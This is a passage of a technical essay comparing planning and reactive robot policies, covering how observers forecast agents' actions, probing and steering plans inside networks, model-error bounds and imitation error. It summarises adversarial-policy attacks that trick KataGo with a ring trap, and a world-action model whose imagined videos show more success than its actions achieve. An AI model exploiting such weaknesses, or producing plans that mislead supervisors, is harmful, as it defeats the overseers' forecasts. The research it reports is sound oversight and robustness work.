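A network that uses no random numbers is repeatable, and it usually gives similar commands for similar inputs. This smoothness can be a disadvantage at the jug, because if half the demonstrators went left and half went right, a policy that learned to output the average movement would steer into it. A diffusion policy can avoid this because it starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different demonstrated movements. It may go left one evening and right the next, as the noisy planner does. However, the planner chooses based on how good the routes are, while the diffusion policy chooses based on how often the demonstrators took them. If they took a bad route 30% of the time, a policy that imitates them well will also take it about 30% of the time.

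Two training runs on the same demonstrations can also produce different networks, because each run starts from different random parameters. The networks may produce the same action in every situation the demonstrations cover, but different actions in one they don't, such as when a plate is wet. Someone who has learned how a robot behaves may have to learn it again after the next update. Planners have this problem too if their model is learned rather than built from hand-written equations.

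An agent can vary its actions and still succeed at a steady rate. Yoo, de la Torre and Yang (2023), in *Dual policy as self-model for planning*, simulated an agent that has to reach a goal before a predator catches it. A purely reactive agent succeeded 65.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 25.4 percentage points. Two agents that also planned succeeded 85.6% and 86.9% of the time, with standard deviations of 13.2 and 6.9 points. The planning agents' success rates varied less even though these agents drew some candidate actions at random and switched at random between planned and unplanned actions. Yoo and colleagues tested the agents in varying environment settings, so these figures don't isolate repeatability. The figures also describe only how episodes ended, not which actions the agents took.

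### The case for planners

Forecastability is a separate matter, because an observer might be able to foresee even a random choice once the agent has made it but not yet carried it out. The argument that planners are easier to forecast relies on three premises:

1. An observer can read the plan before the agent acts on it.
2. The agent then follows the plan.
3. The plan stays valid after a fault.

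If all of these were true, a supervisor could see what a damaged robot was about to do and stop it in time. A reactive policy produces no plan to read, so the supervisor would have to extrapolate from its past behaviour or run a copy of the policy in a simulator.

### Predicting five moves in Sokoban

The most direct comparison is in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024). The paper uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

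Chung and colleagues studied four agents that cover much of the range between planners and reactive policies. MuZero and Thinker search with a learned world model. DRC is a recurrent network that has no separate world model but behaves as if it plans. IMPALA doesn't plan. For each agent, the researchers trained a predictor to forecast the next five actions, and they counted a forecast as correct only if all five were right. A random guess among Sokoban's four moves would succeed about once in 1,000 tries.

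The predictor was right about MuZero 40% of the time without its plan and 87% of the time with it. If mistakes on the five actions were independent, accuracy per action would rise from about 83% to 97%. Forecasts fall short of 100% partly because MuZero searches again at every step, so it may not follow the plan the predictor saw. The plans of the explicit planners were much more informative than the neuron activations of DRC and IMPALA.

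This supports the argument for planners, but Chung and colleagues also ran a copy of the agent in a learned model of the environment and recorded what it did. When the model was accurate, this method predicted the reactive agents' behavior even better than MuZero's plans predicted MuZero's behavior. An observer with a copy of the policy and a good simulator may therefore find a reactive agent easier to predict than a planner. Simulating a planner also takes more computation, because every imagined step requires a complete search. At 800 simulations per search, predicting five moves would take 4,000 simulations.

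Chung and colleagues repeated the comparison in three degraded settings, where the learned world models were less accurate. Forecasts from simulation lost more accuracy than forecasts from plans. One explanation is that the simulator feeds its own predictions back to the policy. After one wrong frame, the simulated copy of the agent responds to a situation that doesn't exist, and its later moves can diverge from those of the real agent. A planner acts on its predictions even when they are false, so its plan can still be a good guide to its next few actions.

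However, the plan may be a poor guide to the results of those actions. If a robot with a weak shoulder motor plans to lift a plate, an observer can correctly predict the command but wrongly expect the plate to leave the table. This may be why Chung and colleagues got more mixed results when their predictors forecast events instead of actions.

The experiment supports reading plans when the observer's simulator is poor, but it doesn't establish how well this works in the first minutes after a sudden fault. Both the agents and the predictors trained in the degraded settings, so the predictors had already seen how those agents behave there. A supervisor whose robot has just snapped a finger has no such examples. Only one agent of each type was trained in each degraded setting, which is also a weak basis for general claims about planners, given how much training runs can differ.

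### Reading plans inside a recurrent network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside a DRC agent playing Sokoban. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. For each square of the maze, a probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. When they drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

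To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers also altered its activations. In levels built with a short and a long route, they added the probes' own vectors to make the network represent the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random vectors. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors. The arrows therefore represent something that partly controls the agent, and an observer can read it before the agent moves.

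Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used similar probes on harder levels and could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. DRC's activations were much less useful to Chung's predictors, even though these looked only five steps ahead, but they had to get the agent's exact sequence of moves right. The box probe only had to predict which way a box would go from each square. Taufeeque and colleagues' probes predicted the agent's own movements less well, scoring 72 out of 100 for prediction quality, compared with 86 for the boxes.

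*Predictive Allostatic Organization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in quite different agents, built on recurrent and spiking networks. Their internal activity predicted broad outcomes, such as whether an agent would later succeed safely and efficiently, better than it predicted specific events, such as the agent's next contact with a threat. An observer who could see a household robot's internal activity might know which dishes will end up in the sink without knowing when the arm will swing out.

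These results also make planners harder to distinguish from reactive policies. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that certain channels in the same kind of network store future moves. The connections between these channels encode how each action changes a position, which is part of what a world model does. It is less clear whether the network compares complete alternatives. Bush and colleagues interpret its revisions as a search that evaluates plans. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it holds several plans at once and picks the best, but they have low confidence in this negative result.

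So the first premise isn't limited to explicit planners, but to read a plan from activations, an observer first has to guess which concepts the network uses and train a probe for each. This is unusually easy in Sokoban because the network's internal grid lines up with the squares of the maze, while a VLA has no comparable map of the kitchen.

### Plans that nobody can read, or that the agent doesn't follow

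Explicit planners can also be hard to interpret. An observer can list the moves MuZero is considering, but its hidden states don't show the boards it expects. To see those, the observer needs a network that has also learned to reconstruct its observations. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), learning to do this also made the model more accurate. Even then, MuZero's predictions become inaccurate over longer rollouts, according to *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024). MuZero still plays well because further planning corrects the errors, but they would mislead an observer who relied on the later part of a rollout.

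World action models (WAMs) look more promising when they generate a video of what the robot is about to do. But Fast-WAM can act without one, and *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) describes another model that can, AHA-WAM, in which a slow world planner passes a compressed context to a faster policy. The researchers had to adapt two existing WAMs to output future observations before they could plan with them.

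When a video does exist, the robot's actions may not match it. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) tested this at four points during the fine-tuning of a WAM, using 100 pairs of rollouts started from 20 initial situations. In one rollout of each pair, the WAM continued its own video. In the other, a separate world model predicted the results of the WAM's actions. The same classifier then judged whether the final image of each rollout showed a completed task.

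As fine-tuning went on, the share of the WAM's own videos that ended in success rose from 18% to 50%. The predicted results of its actions stayed between 6% and 13%. By the last checkpoint, the gap was 41 percentage points. A supervisor watching the videos would have seen a robot that was improving steadily, while the actions hardly improved at all. (The comparison is between the predictions of two models, and the second model could be too pessimistic. A test on real robots would be stronger evidence.)

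*Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) proposes a measure that uses the real outcome. The robot carries out its predicted actions, and the score is the similarity between the predicted observations and the real ones. The paper also suggests why these observations can differ. In a WAM that generates video and actions together, only a shared internal representation keeps them consistent. Designs such as LingBot-VA predict the future first and then infer the actions that would bring it about, so they are explicitly trained to match actions to the predicted future.

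MPC departs from its plan because it replans after every command, which lets it respond quickly to surprises. The rest of each plan is therefore only a provisional forecast. Executing more of each plan before replanning gives an observer a longer reliable forecast, but the agent then reacts more slowly to surprises, which can make it harder to recover.

### When the situation changes under the plan

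Bush and colleagues changed mazes to test whether a network would revise its plan. When they added a wall mid-game to block the route the network had planned for a box, it changed its plan to a new route over the next few steps in all five examples they show. When they removed walls to open up a shorter route, it changed its plan in only three of five examples. They suggest that the network may stop searching once it has a complete route.

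These examples are hand-built illustrations, not a measured success rate, and a new wall is a change in the environment rather than a fault. They still illustrate two different problems for an observer. After a wall appears, the plan the observer just read is wrong, and the observer needs to read the agent's plan again. After a wall disappears, the old plan may still accurately forecast what the agent will do, even though it is no longer the best plan.

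Monitoring can detect some outdated plans. WAMs typically carry out a fixed number of predicted actions before they predict again, which wastes computation when all goes well and risks acting on an old prediction when something changes. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) adds a small network that repeatedly checks whether the predicted future still fits the camera image, the remaining actions and the instruction. If it doesn't, the robot replans. The network has to learn which mismatches matter, because a slight drift of the arm can leave the plan valid while a small change in the robot's contact with a plate can make the next action fail.

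Such a check may miss faults unlike the ones it was trained on. The planner's world model has a related weakness. *What model does MuZero learn?* reports that MuZero's model becomes less accurate the more behaviour differs from the behaviour that generated its training data. A fault may force a robot into movements it has rarely made, so its plans may become less accurate when a supervisor most wants to rely on them.

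### Forecasting from past behaviour

An observer who can't read an agent's plan or run a copy of the agent has to rely on its past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove that this behaviour can establish little about what the agent will do after a shift. They assume that the agent acts as if it were maximising expected success according to some internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in training. Their result doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, so it covers both planners and reactive policies whose behaviour fits this description.

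Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, A has a good outcome in 40% of patients and B in 60%. The system then has to treat patients who also take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure at a healthy level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree about everything in the training data. In one, fixing the blood pressure changes the success rates to 20% for A and 80% for B. In the other, it changes them to 80% for A and 40% for B. However long an observer watched the system in training, they could not predict which treatment it would now choose.

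They call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. For an outcome $Y$ that is either good (1) or bad (0), and with no further information about the case, their condition for ruling out a decision $d^*$ is that some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(z, Y=1) + P_{d^*}(z, Y=0) > 1,$$

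where $z$ is the condition that the shift imposes and both probabilities come from training. For the medical system, the two possible sums are 0.6 and 0.2, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

This condition is hard to meet. Neither probability can be larger than the frequency of $z$ in training, so the sum can exceed 1 only if $z$ was present in more than half of the training cases, averaged over the two decisions. A jammed joint would almost never be that common. The theorem allows for every internal model that fits the data, including very strange ones, and an observer with reasonable assumptions about the agent can often do better. But the theorem weakens the idea that a long record of good behaviour makes an agent predictable after a new fault. It also strengthens the case for inspecting plans and models, which can provide information that behaviour alone does not.

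### Training a policy to be predictable

Designers can also make predictability part of what an agent learns. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, trained a policy together with a model that predicts its next compressed observation, and rewarded the policy for staying where those predictions are accurate. The policy receives

$$\tilde r = r + \lambda\left[\log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t) - \log \phi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\right].$$

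Here $r$ is the ordinary reward, $\phi$ compresses the real state $s_{t+1}$ into a code $z_{t+1}$, and $m$ predicts that code from the previous code and action. The objective penalizes the policy by $\lambda$ for each bit it needs from the new observation that the model didn't predict. The policy can reduce this penalty by ignoring irrelevant detail or avoiding situations that are hard to predict.

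In a driving simulation, policies under a tight limit on information passed fewer cars and kept a larger distance from the car in front. Tailgating requires close attention to the other driver, so it uses more bits. These reactive policies act predictably without searching through possible futures, though they can use their model to fill in for a missing observation.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that if the policy uses at most $C$ bits per episode, acting on predictions alone lowers its expected reward by at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible total. This guarantee is weak in practice because it permits a loss of the entire maximum reward once $C$ reaches 2. At 0.3 bits per observation, one of the rates they used, the policy would exceed 2 bits after about seven observations.

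The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. When the researchers randomly dropped observations from two simulated walking and running robots, their method earned more reward than the alternatives once a larger share was missing, including ordinary policies that filled the gaps with a separately learned model. On a simulated four-legged robot, the compressed policies also handled heavier body parts and lower friction better than an uncompressed policy did. These policies had trained under normal conditions and encountered the changes only in the test, unlike Chung's agents in the degraded settings. Missing observations resemble a sensor fault, so this is some evidence that a predictable reactive policy can also be robust.

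Policies that use few bits are more predictable but often earn less reward on the tasks they trained for, a trade-off that Eysenbach and colleagues think is probably unavoidable. They also measured predictability with the agent's own model, not with an outside observer's forecasts. A car that keeps its distance should be easier for a passenger to anticipate, partly because it avoids situations in which it would have to react quickly, but a brake fault could put it in one of those situations anyway.

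## How model error misleads a planner and unfamiliar states mislead a policy

Small mistakes can add up in both kinds of agent. A planner's mistakes accumulate inside its rollouts, before the robot has moved, while a reactive policy's accumulate in the real world, because each wrong action changes what the policy observes next.

### Errors inside a rollout

Suppose a world model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, and its errors are independent. The probability that a rollout contains no errors is then $0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$ for 15 steps, $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$ for 50 steps, and $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ for 100 steps.

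A real model's predictions often drift gradually away from what actually happens. If a robot's shoulder motor is weak and the model overestimates each lift by 1 mm, the predicted hand is 15 mm too high after 15 commands. The drift can also speed up, because the model takes its own predictions as input. A slightly wrong predicted image may be unlike anything in the training data, so the next error may be larger than any the designers measured on real images. But many errors are harmless. A model that gets the colour of the sink wrong will still rank the grips correctly.

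Replanning corrects the robot's estimate of its own position but not the model. The next 15-step rollout therefore contains the same 15 mm error, and the planner picks its next command by comparing such rollouts. If the model predicts that a mug stays put on a plate at any tilt, a planner that replans 20 times a second will keep making the same bad choice until the mug starts to slide. Replanning helps most when an error becomes visible while there is still time to undo it.

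### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved a limit on how far a model's errors can distort the predicted score of a policy. Their *simulation lemma* covers an environment with $N$ states, in which the agent always observes the state and keeps separate statistics for every state and action. Every expected reward and every transition probability in the model must be within $\alpha$ of the truth. The predicted average reward over $T$ steps is then within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, for any policy whose average reward settles down within about $T$ steps, if $\alpha$ is at most of the order of

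$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{N\,T\,G_{\max}}\right)^2,$$

where $G_{\max}$ is the highest possible average reward. With 100 states, 100 steps, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the probabilities would have to be accurate to about one part in ten billion, ignoring constants. Kearns and Singh only needed to show that the requirement grows polynomially, so they had no reason to make it practical.

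Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the form that researchers now usually use. It discounts a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ works as an effective horizon. For rewards between 0 and 1, the true value $V$ of a policy and its value $\hat V$ in the model satisfy

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

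Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the predicted reward, and $\epsilon_T$ is the largest sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute differences between true and predicted probabilities. Half of $\epsilon_T$ is therefore the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states in the worst case. Reward errors grow in proportion to the horizon and transition errors grow with its square, which is why *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats reward errors as less severe.

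Take an effective horizon of 100 steps ($\gamma = 0.99$), perfect knowledge of rewards and a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. The bound is then 99, but no policy can score more than 100 or less than 0, so it guarantees almost nothing. Lobel and Parr traced the problem to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace another 1% at every step even after it has misplaced everything. They instead tracked how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap, and got

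$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)},$$

which is 49.7 in this case. Nobody can improve on it under the same assumptions, because Lobel and Parr constructed an example that reaches it exactly. In kitchen terms, a robot earns a point for every step that it holds an intact plate. Its model predicts that the plate never breaks, while in reality the plate breaks with a probability of 1% per step and earns nothing afterwards. The model predicts a score of 100 and the true value is 50.3.

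A planner can lose more than this, because it may both overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one. Lobel and Parr show that its loss is at most twice the bound. The figures below are for an effective horizon of 100 steps and a maximum score of 100.

| Probability misplaced per step | Usual bound | Tight bound | Limit on the planner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
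| 1% | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |
| 10% | 990 | 90.8 | 100 |

Replanning doesn't remove these limits. The policy in the lemma already chooses each action from the real current state, so the bound also applies to an agent that observes the state and replans at every step with the same wrong model.

The bounds are so loose partly because they require the same accuracy in every state, while in practice an error matters only in the states the agent visits. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves the lemma by adding up one-step errors along the path the policy takes in the real environment, so a model that is wrong about wet plates does no harm to a robot that lifts only dry ones. The paper concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that further progress has to come from training models differently, because better analysis of the same gap won't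 help.

The 2022 survey gives a version of the lemma that requires the model to be accurate only on average over the training data, but its bound adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. This difference can be large for a planner, since designers use planners to find better actions than those in the data. After a fault, even the old actions have new results, so a low average error on old data is weak evidence that the model is still accurate.

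### Shorter horizons for worse models

If errors grow with the horizon, a planner with a poor model may do better by looking less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, worked out when this is true. Their planner estimates transition probabilities from $n$ samples of every action in every state. It then finds the best policy in that model for a discount factor $\gamma$, which may be lower than the factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ that determines its real score. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its loss is no more than

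$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at this $\gamma$ under some set of transition probabilities. The term on the left is the cost of ignoring distant rewards, and it falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The term on the right is the cost of model error. It rises with $\gamma$ and falls with more data. The best horizon is therefore usually somewhere in between, and it gets longer as the model improves.

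Jiang and colleagues compare this with overfitting in statistics. If a planner considers only the next reward, the same policy is best whatever the transition probabilities are (barring ties). As the horizon lengthens, more policies could be optimal, so there are more ways for chance patterns in the data to lead the planner to choose the wrong one.

The experiments used 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. The true discount factor was 0.99, and each dataset contained between 5 and 50 short sequences of random actions. The best discount factor for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of two or three steps instead of 100. I would not apply these numbers to a more complex environment such as a kitchen.

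Random transitions soon scatter the agent regardless of where it started, so its early choices have little effect later on. But a robot that has to move a mug before it can lift a plate needs to look further ahead.

The same pattern appeared in RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover searches a grid for valuable rocks. This planner had an exact simulator but could sample only a limited number of trajectories before each move. An intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as Jiang and colleagues raised the number of trajectories from 5,000 to 100,000. Sampling few trajectories seems to favour short horizons, much as having little data does.

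Just after a fault, a robot has few observations of its damaged body, which suggests it should plan only a few steps ahead at first. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it assumes that the data come from the environment the agent now acts in. More data from the undamaged robot would not make the model more accurate about the damaged one.

The planning horizon can vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao et al., 2019) sets it using a learned estimate of how much model error accumulates around each state. The paper uses this to train policies more efficiently, but a planner could apply the same idea while acting, looking far ahead with dry plates but only a few steps with wet ones.

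### Search finds the model's mistakes

A planner acts on the highest-scoring rollout, which may rank first because the plan is good or because the model mispredicts its outcome. *Model exploitation* is a planner's tendency to select plans that look good only because of model error.

Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true value of 10, and the model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the 1,000 errors averages about 3.2, so the planner chooses a plan that scores about 13.2 on average but has a true value of 10. The average overestimate is about 1.5 with ten plans and 3.9 with 10,000.

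When all the plans are equally good, this makes the planner overconfident almost every time but does no other harm. It does more harm when the model is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose 900 of the plans are ordinary, with a true value of 10 and a scoring error of 0.2, and the other 100 are strange, such as flicking the plate towards the sink, with a true value of 9 and a scoring error of 1. The highest score is about 10.6 among the ordinary plans and about 11.5 among the strange ones, and the planner picks a strange plan about 99% of the time. If it compared only nine ordinary plans and one strange one, it would pick the strange one about 10% of the time, so searching more plans makes this planner's choices worse.

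Averaging more rollouts reduces the search noise that made the robot waver between two routes around the jug, but it doesn't correct the model's error, because every rollout uses the same faulty model.

Assuming independent errors exaggerates the problem in one respect, because similar plans tend to share their errors, and overrating every plan by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. But a fault can make the model overrate some plans more than others. When the shoulder motor weakens, plans that rely on the shoulder work less well, but the model still scores them as highly as before. If those were the best plans for the undamaged robot, the planner will keep choosing them.

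### What the remedies cost

One remedy is a *model ensemble*, a set of models trained from different starting parameters or on different samples of the data. The planner runs each candidate plan through all of them and averages the scores. With five models whose errors are independent, the planner in the example would pick a strange plan about 18% of the time instead of 99%. It would also need five times the computation, or have to consider a fifth as many plans in the same time. The errors are often not independent, however. For example, five models that learned from an undamaged robot will all predict that the shoulder lifts normally.

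The planner can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty, which it might estimate from how much the models in an ensemble disagree. In the example with a single model, subtracting two standard deviations from each score would cut the share of strange choices to about 6%. The penalty depends on a good estimate of the uncertainty, and it makes the planner reject unfamiliar plans that are good.

Kearns and Singh built a strict version of this caution into their algorithm. It treats a state as known only after the agent has tried every action there many times. When the agent plans for reward, it uses a model where every step out of the known states leads to a dead end with no reward. Apart from small estimation errors, this model never overstates the reward a plan would earn in reality. The guarantee requires a number of tries per state that grows with $(N\,T\,G_{\max}/\varepsilon)^4$, or about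 $10^{20}$ for the earlier case of 100 states and 100 steps, ignoring constants. A fault also makes the old counts misleading, because the algorithm still treats a state as known if the agent visited it often before the damage.

A less demanding approach is to keep candidate plans near the training data, for instance by drawing them from a policy that imitates the demonstrators. The search then rarely includes flicking the plate, but it also rarely includes responses the demonstrators never showed, and after a fault one of those may be the only one that works. All of these remedies make a planner behave more like a reactive policy, so it loses some of the flexibility that was the reason for planning. Correcting the model after the fault avoids this loss, but the robot first has to collect the data.

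### An imitator among unfamiliar states

A reactive policy can't exploit a model while it acts, but its small errors can still grow into large ones. If the demonstrators always held plates level and a policy that imitates them tilts one by five degrees, the next camera image shows a tilted plate, which appears nowhere in the demonstrations. The policy's next command is therefore less reliable and may tilt the plate further.

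Supervised learning theory usually assumes that a system will face the same kind of inputs in use as in training. An imitator breaks this assumption because its own actions affect its later inputs. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) show that the resulting errors compound, and that the bound on how much worse the imitator performs than the expert it copies grows with the square of the task length.

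The square comes from counting when the first mistake can happen and how many steps it can affect. Suppose the imitator makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in states the demonstrators visit, and each wrong step adds at most 1 to the loss. In a task of $T$ steps, it has $T$ chances to make its first mistake. In the worst case, that mistake leads to an unfamiliar state and the imitator gets every later step wrong, for up to $T$ steps. The expected extra loss is therefore at most $T^2\varepsilon$. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the bound would be $T\varepsilon$.

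For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, $T\varepsilon$ is 1 and $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100, which is every step of the task. The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound overstates even the worst case, because a late mistake can affect only the few steps that remain. A policy that never recovers from its first mistake would get 37 steps wrong on average. With the same error rate, a policy that gets back to a familiar state within five steps of each mistake would get about five wrong.

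Ross and Bagnell propose training the imitator over several rounds of interaction, gradually shifting control from the expert to the learned policy. During training, the policy then encounters situations caused by its own mistakes and learns what the expert would do in them. They tested their methods on two video games: Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a human expert, and Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner as the expert. In Mario Bros., a reactive policy learned from the planner's choices and didn't have to search when it played.

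This training needs an expert who can supply the right action in the situations the learner gets into. It doesn't prepare the policy for a fault unless the expert also practises with damaged equipment. With a weak shoulder motor, the arm may reach an unfamiliar position on the first lift, before the policy has made any mistake.

### The two bounds at 100 steps

Lobel and Parr's overlap argument also applies to a task of exactly 100 steps without discounting, which allows a fairer comparison with the imitator. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, its estimate of a given policy's score can be wrong by up to 36.6 points out of 100.

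| | Planner with a 1% model error | Imitator with a 1% action error |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the 1% | probability placed on wrong next states, at most, for every state and action | chance of a wrong action, on average over the demonstrators' states |
| Usual quadratic bound | 99 (discounted) | 100 |
| Closer count | 36.6 for scoring one policy, 73.2 for the planner's loss | 37.2 |
| Standard of comparison | the best possible policy | the demonstrator |
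| Other assumptions | observed states, and a search that finds the model's best policy | cost of at most 1 per step |

The figures 36.6 and 37.2 are close because both worst cases describe the same process, a 1% chance at every step of going permanently wrong. They differ slightly only because the first step can be wrong in one case and not in the other. The planner's figure doubles because the planner uses the faulty scores to choose between policies. But the planner's loss is measured against the best possible policy, while the imitator's is measured against its demonstrator, so an imitator can match a poor demonstrator perfectly and still do badly.

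These numbers therefore don't show which design is better. A designer can estimate an imitator's error rate by testing it on unseen demonstrations, while nobody can check a kitchen model for every state and action. But a planner's world model can learn from clumsy or failed attempts, which also show what actions do, whereas plain behaviour cloning would copy the clumsiness. A model may therefore have useful data about tilted plates when an imitator has none.

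Neither 1% figure holds after a serious fault. Losing motor power can make the model wrong about every lift and put the policy in states where its measured error rate doesn't apply.

### Go programs that search with perfect rules

In the board game Go, a planner's model can be exact. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses the rules to work out the board after any sequence of moves. Like AlphaZero, it combines Monte Carlo tree search with a network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Researchers measure its search in *visits* per move, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

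Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its parameters. It plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

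KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. The original attack then nearly stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and new attackers beat all of them. The defences were later versions of KataGo with more of this training, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network.

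| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | no search | 100% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
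| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

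Without search, KataGo is a reactive policy, so the top rows compare the two designs using the same network. The planner did better, and more search helped, but at a steep price. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, and the program still lost most of its games. (Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of the two highest settings, so the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance.)

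An earlier attack by the same group tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but only 15% once KataGo had eight visits per move. A stronger version, which fully simulated KataGo's search, still won 88%. A premature pass loses within a move or two, so even a small search can reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner. The ring trap takes much longer to close, so most lines of search stop before the capture and the program relies on the network's estimate, which wrongly treats the ring as safe. A correct model makes up for a faulty learned evaluation only when the search goes far enough to make the evaluation unnecessary.

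Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolutional networks like KataGo's as the cause, since the vision transformer was vulnerable to the same trap. They think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself may rarely encounter these rings and so never learn to evaluate them. If they are right, KataGo has a form of the imitator's problem, because its network has to evaluate states that its training rarely produced.

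The win rates don't indicate how often a planner would fail after an ordinary fault, such as a broken motor, because ordinary faults don't result from a search for weaknesses. This attacker was trained to find one, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. A human can also exploit the weakness. A Go expert in Wang's group learned the trap by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

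## Recovering from damaged bodies and changed dynamics

The usual argument for planners after damage is that they can replan. If a robot's motor is weak, a reactive policy keeps giving the commands it learned on an undamaged robot, while a planner detects that the arm is too low and searches for another way to reach the goal. *STORM* (2025) presents recovery from failure as the main advantage of search over reactive control. In its example, a robot has to put a carrot on a plate. A VLA called CogACT fails at first and then stays stuck in the same failing behaviour. STORM also uses a VLA to propose actions, but simulates them in a world model. The failing action gets a low score, so the search continues until it finds one that works.

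This is a single example, and it involves a failed attempt rather than a damaged robot. The search succeeds because the world model correctly predicts that the first action will fail. A damaged robot's world model may not predict correctly, because it learned how the undamaged body moves.

### A cart with a weak motor

Suppose a cart at position $x$ has to reach 0, and each command $u$ moves it according to

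$$x_{t+1} = x_t + b\,u_t,$$

where $b$ is the strength of the motor. A healthy motor has $b = 1$, and the cart starts at 8. The planner's world model assumes $b = 1$, so its search finds that a command of −8 leads to 0. A reactive policy that learned from demonstrators with a healthy motor also commands $-x$. Both reach the target in one step.

If the motor loses half its strength, $b$ falls to 0.5. The planner commands −8, but the cart only gets to 4. The planner then replans and commands −4, which moves the cart to 2, and the next step takes it to 1. The reactive policy moves the cart through the same positions because it also observes where the cart is before each command, so replanning gives the planner no advantage here.

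Feedback also fails in the same way for the planner and the policy. If a mechanic fits the wrong gear and $b$ becomes 2.5, the cart goes from 8 to −12, then to 18 and −27. Each step multiplies the position by $1-b$, so the cart approaches 0 only if $b$ is between 0 and 2. More rollouts or a longer horizon would not help the planner, because it already finds the best command under its model.

The planner recovers if it also corrects its model. After the first step it can estimate

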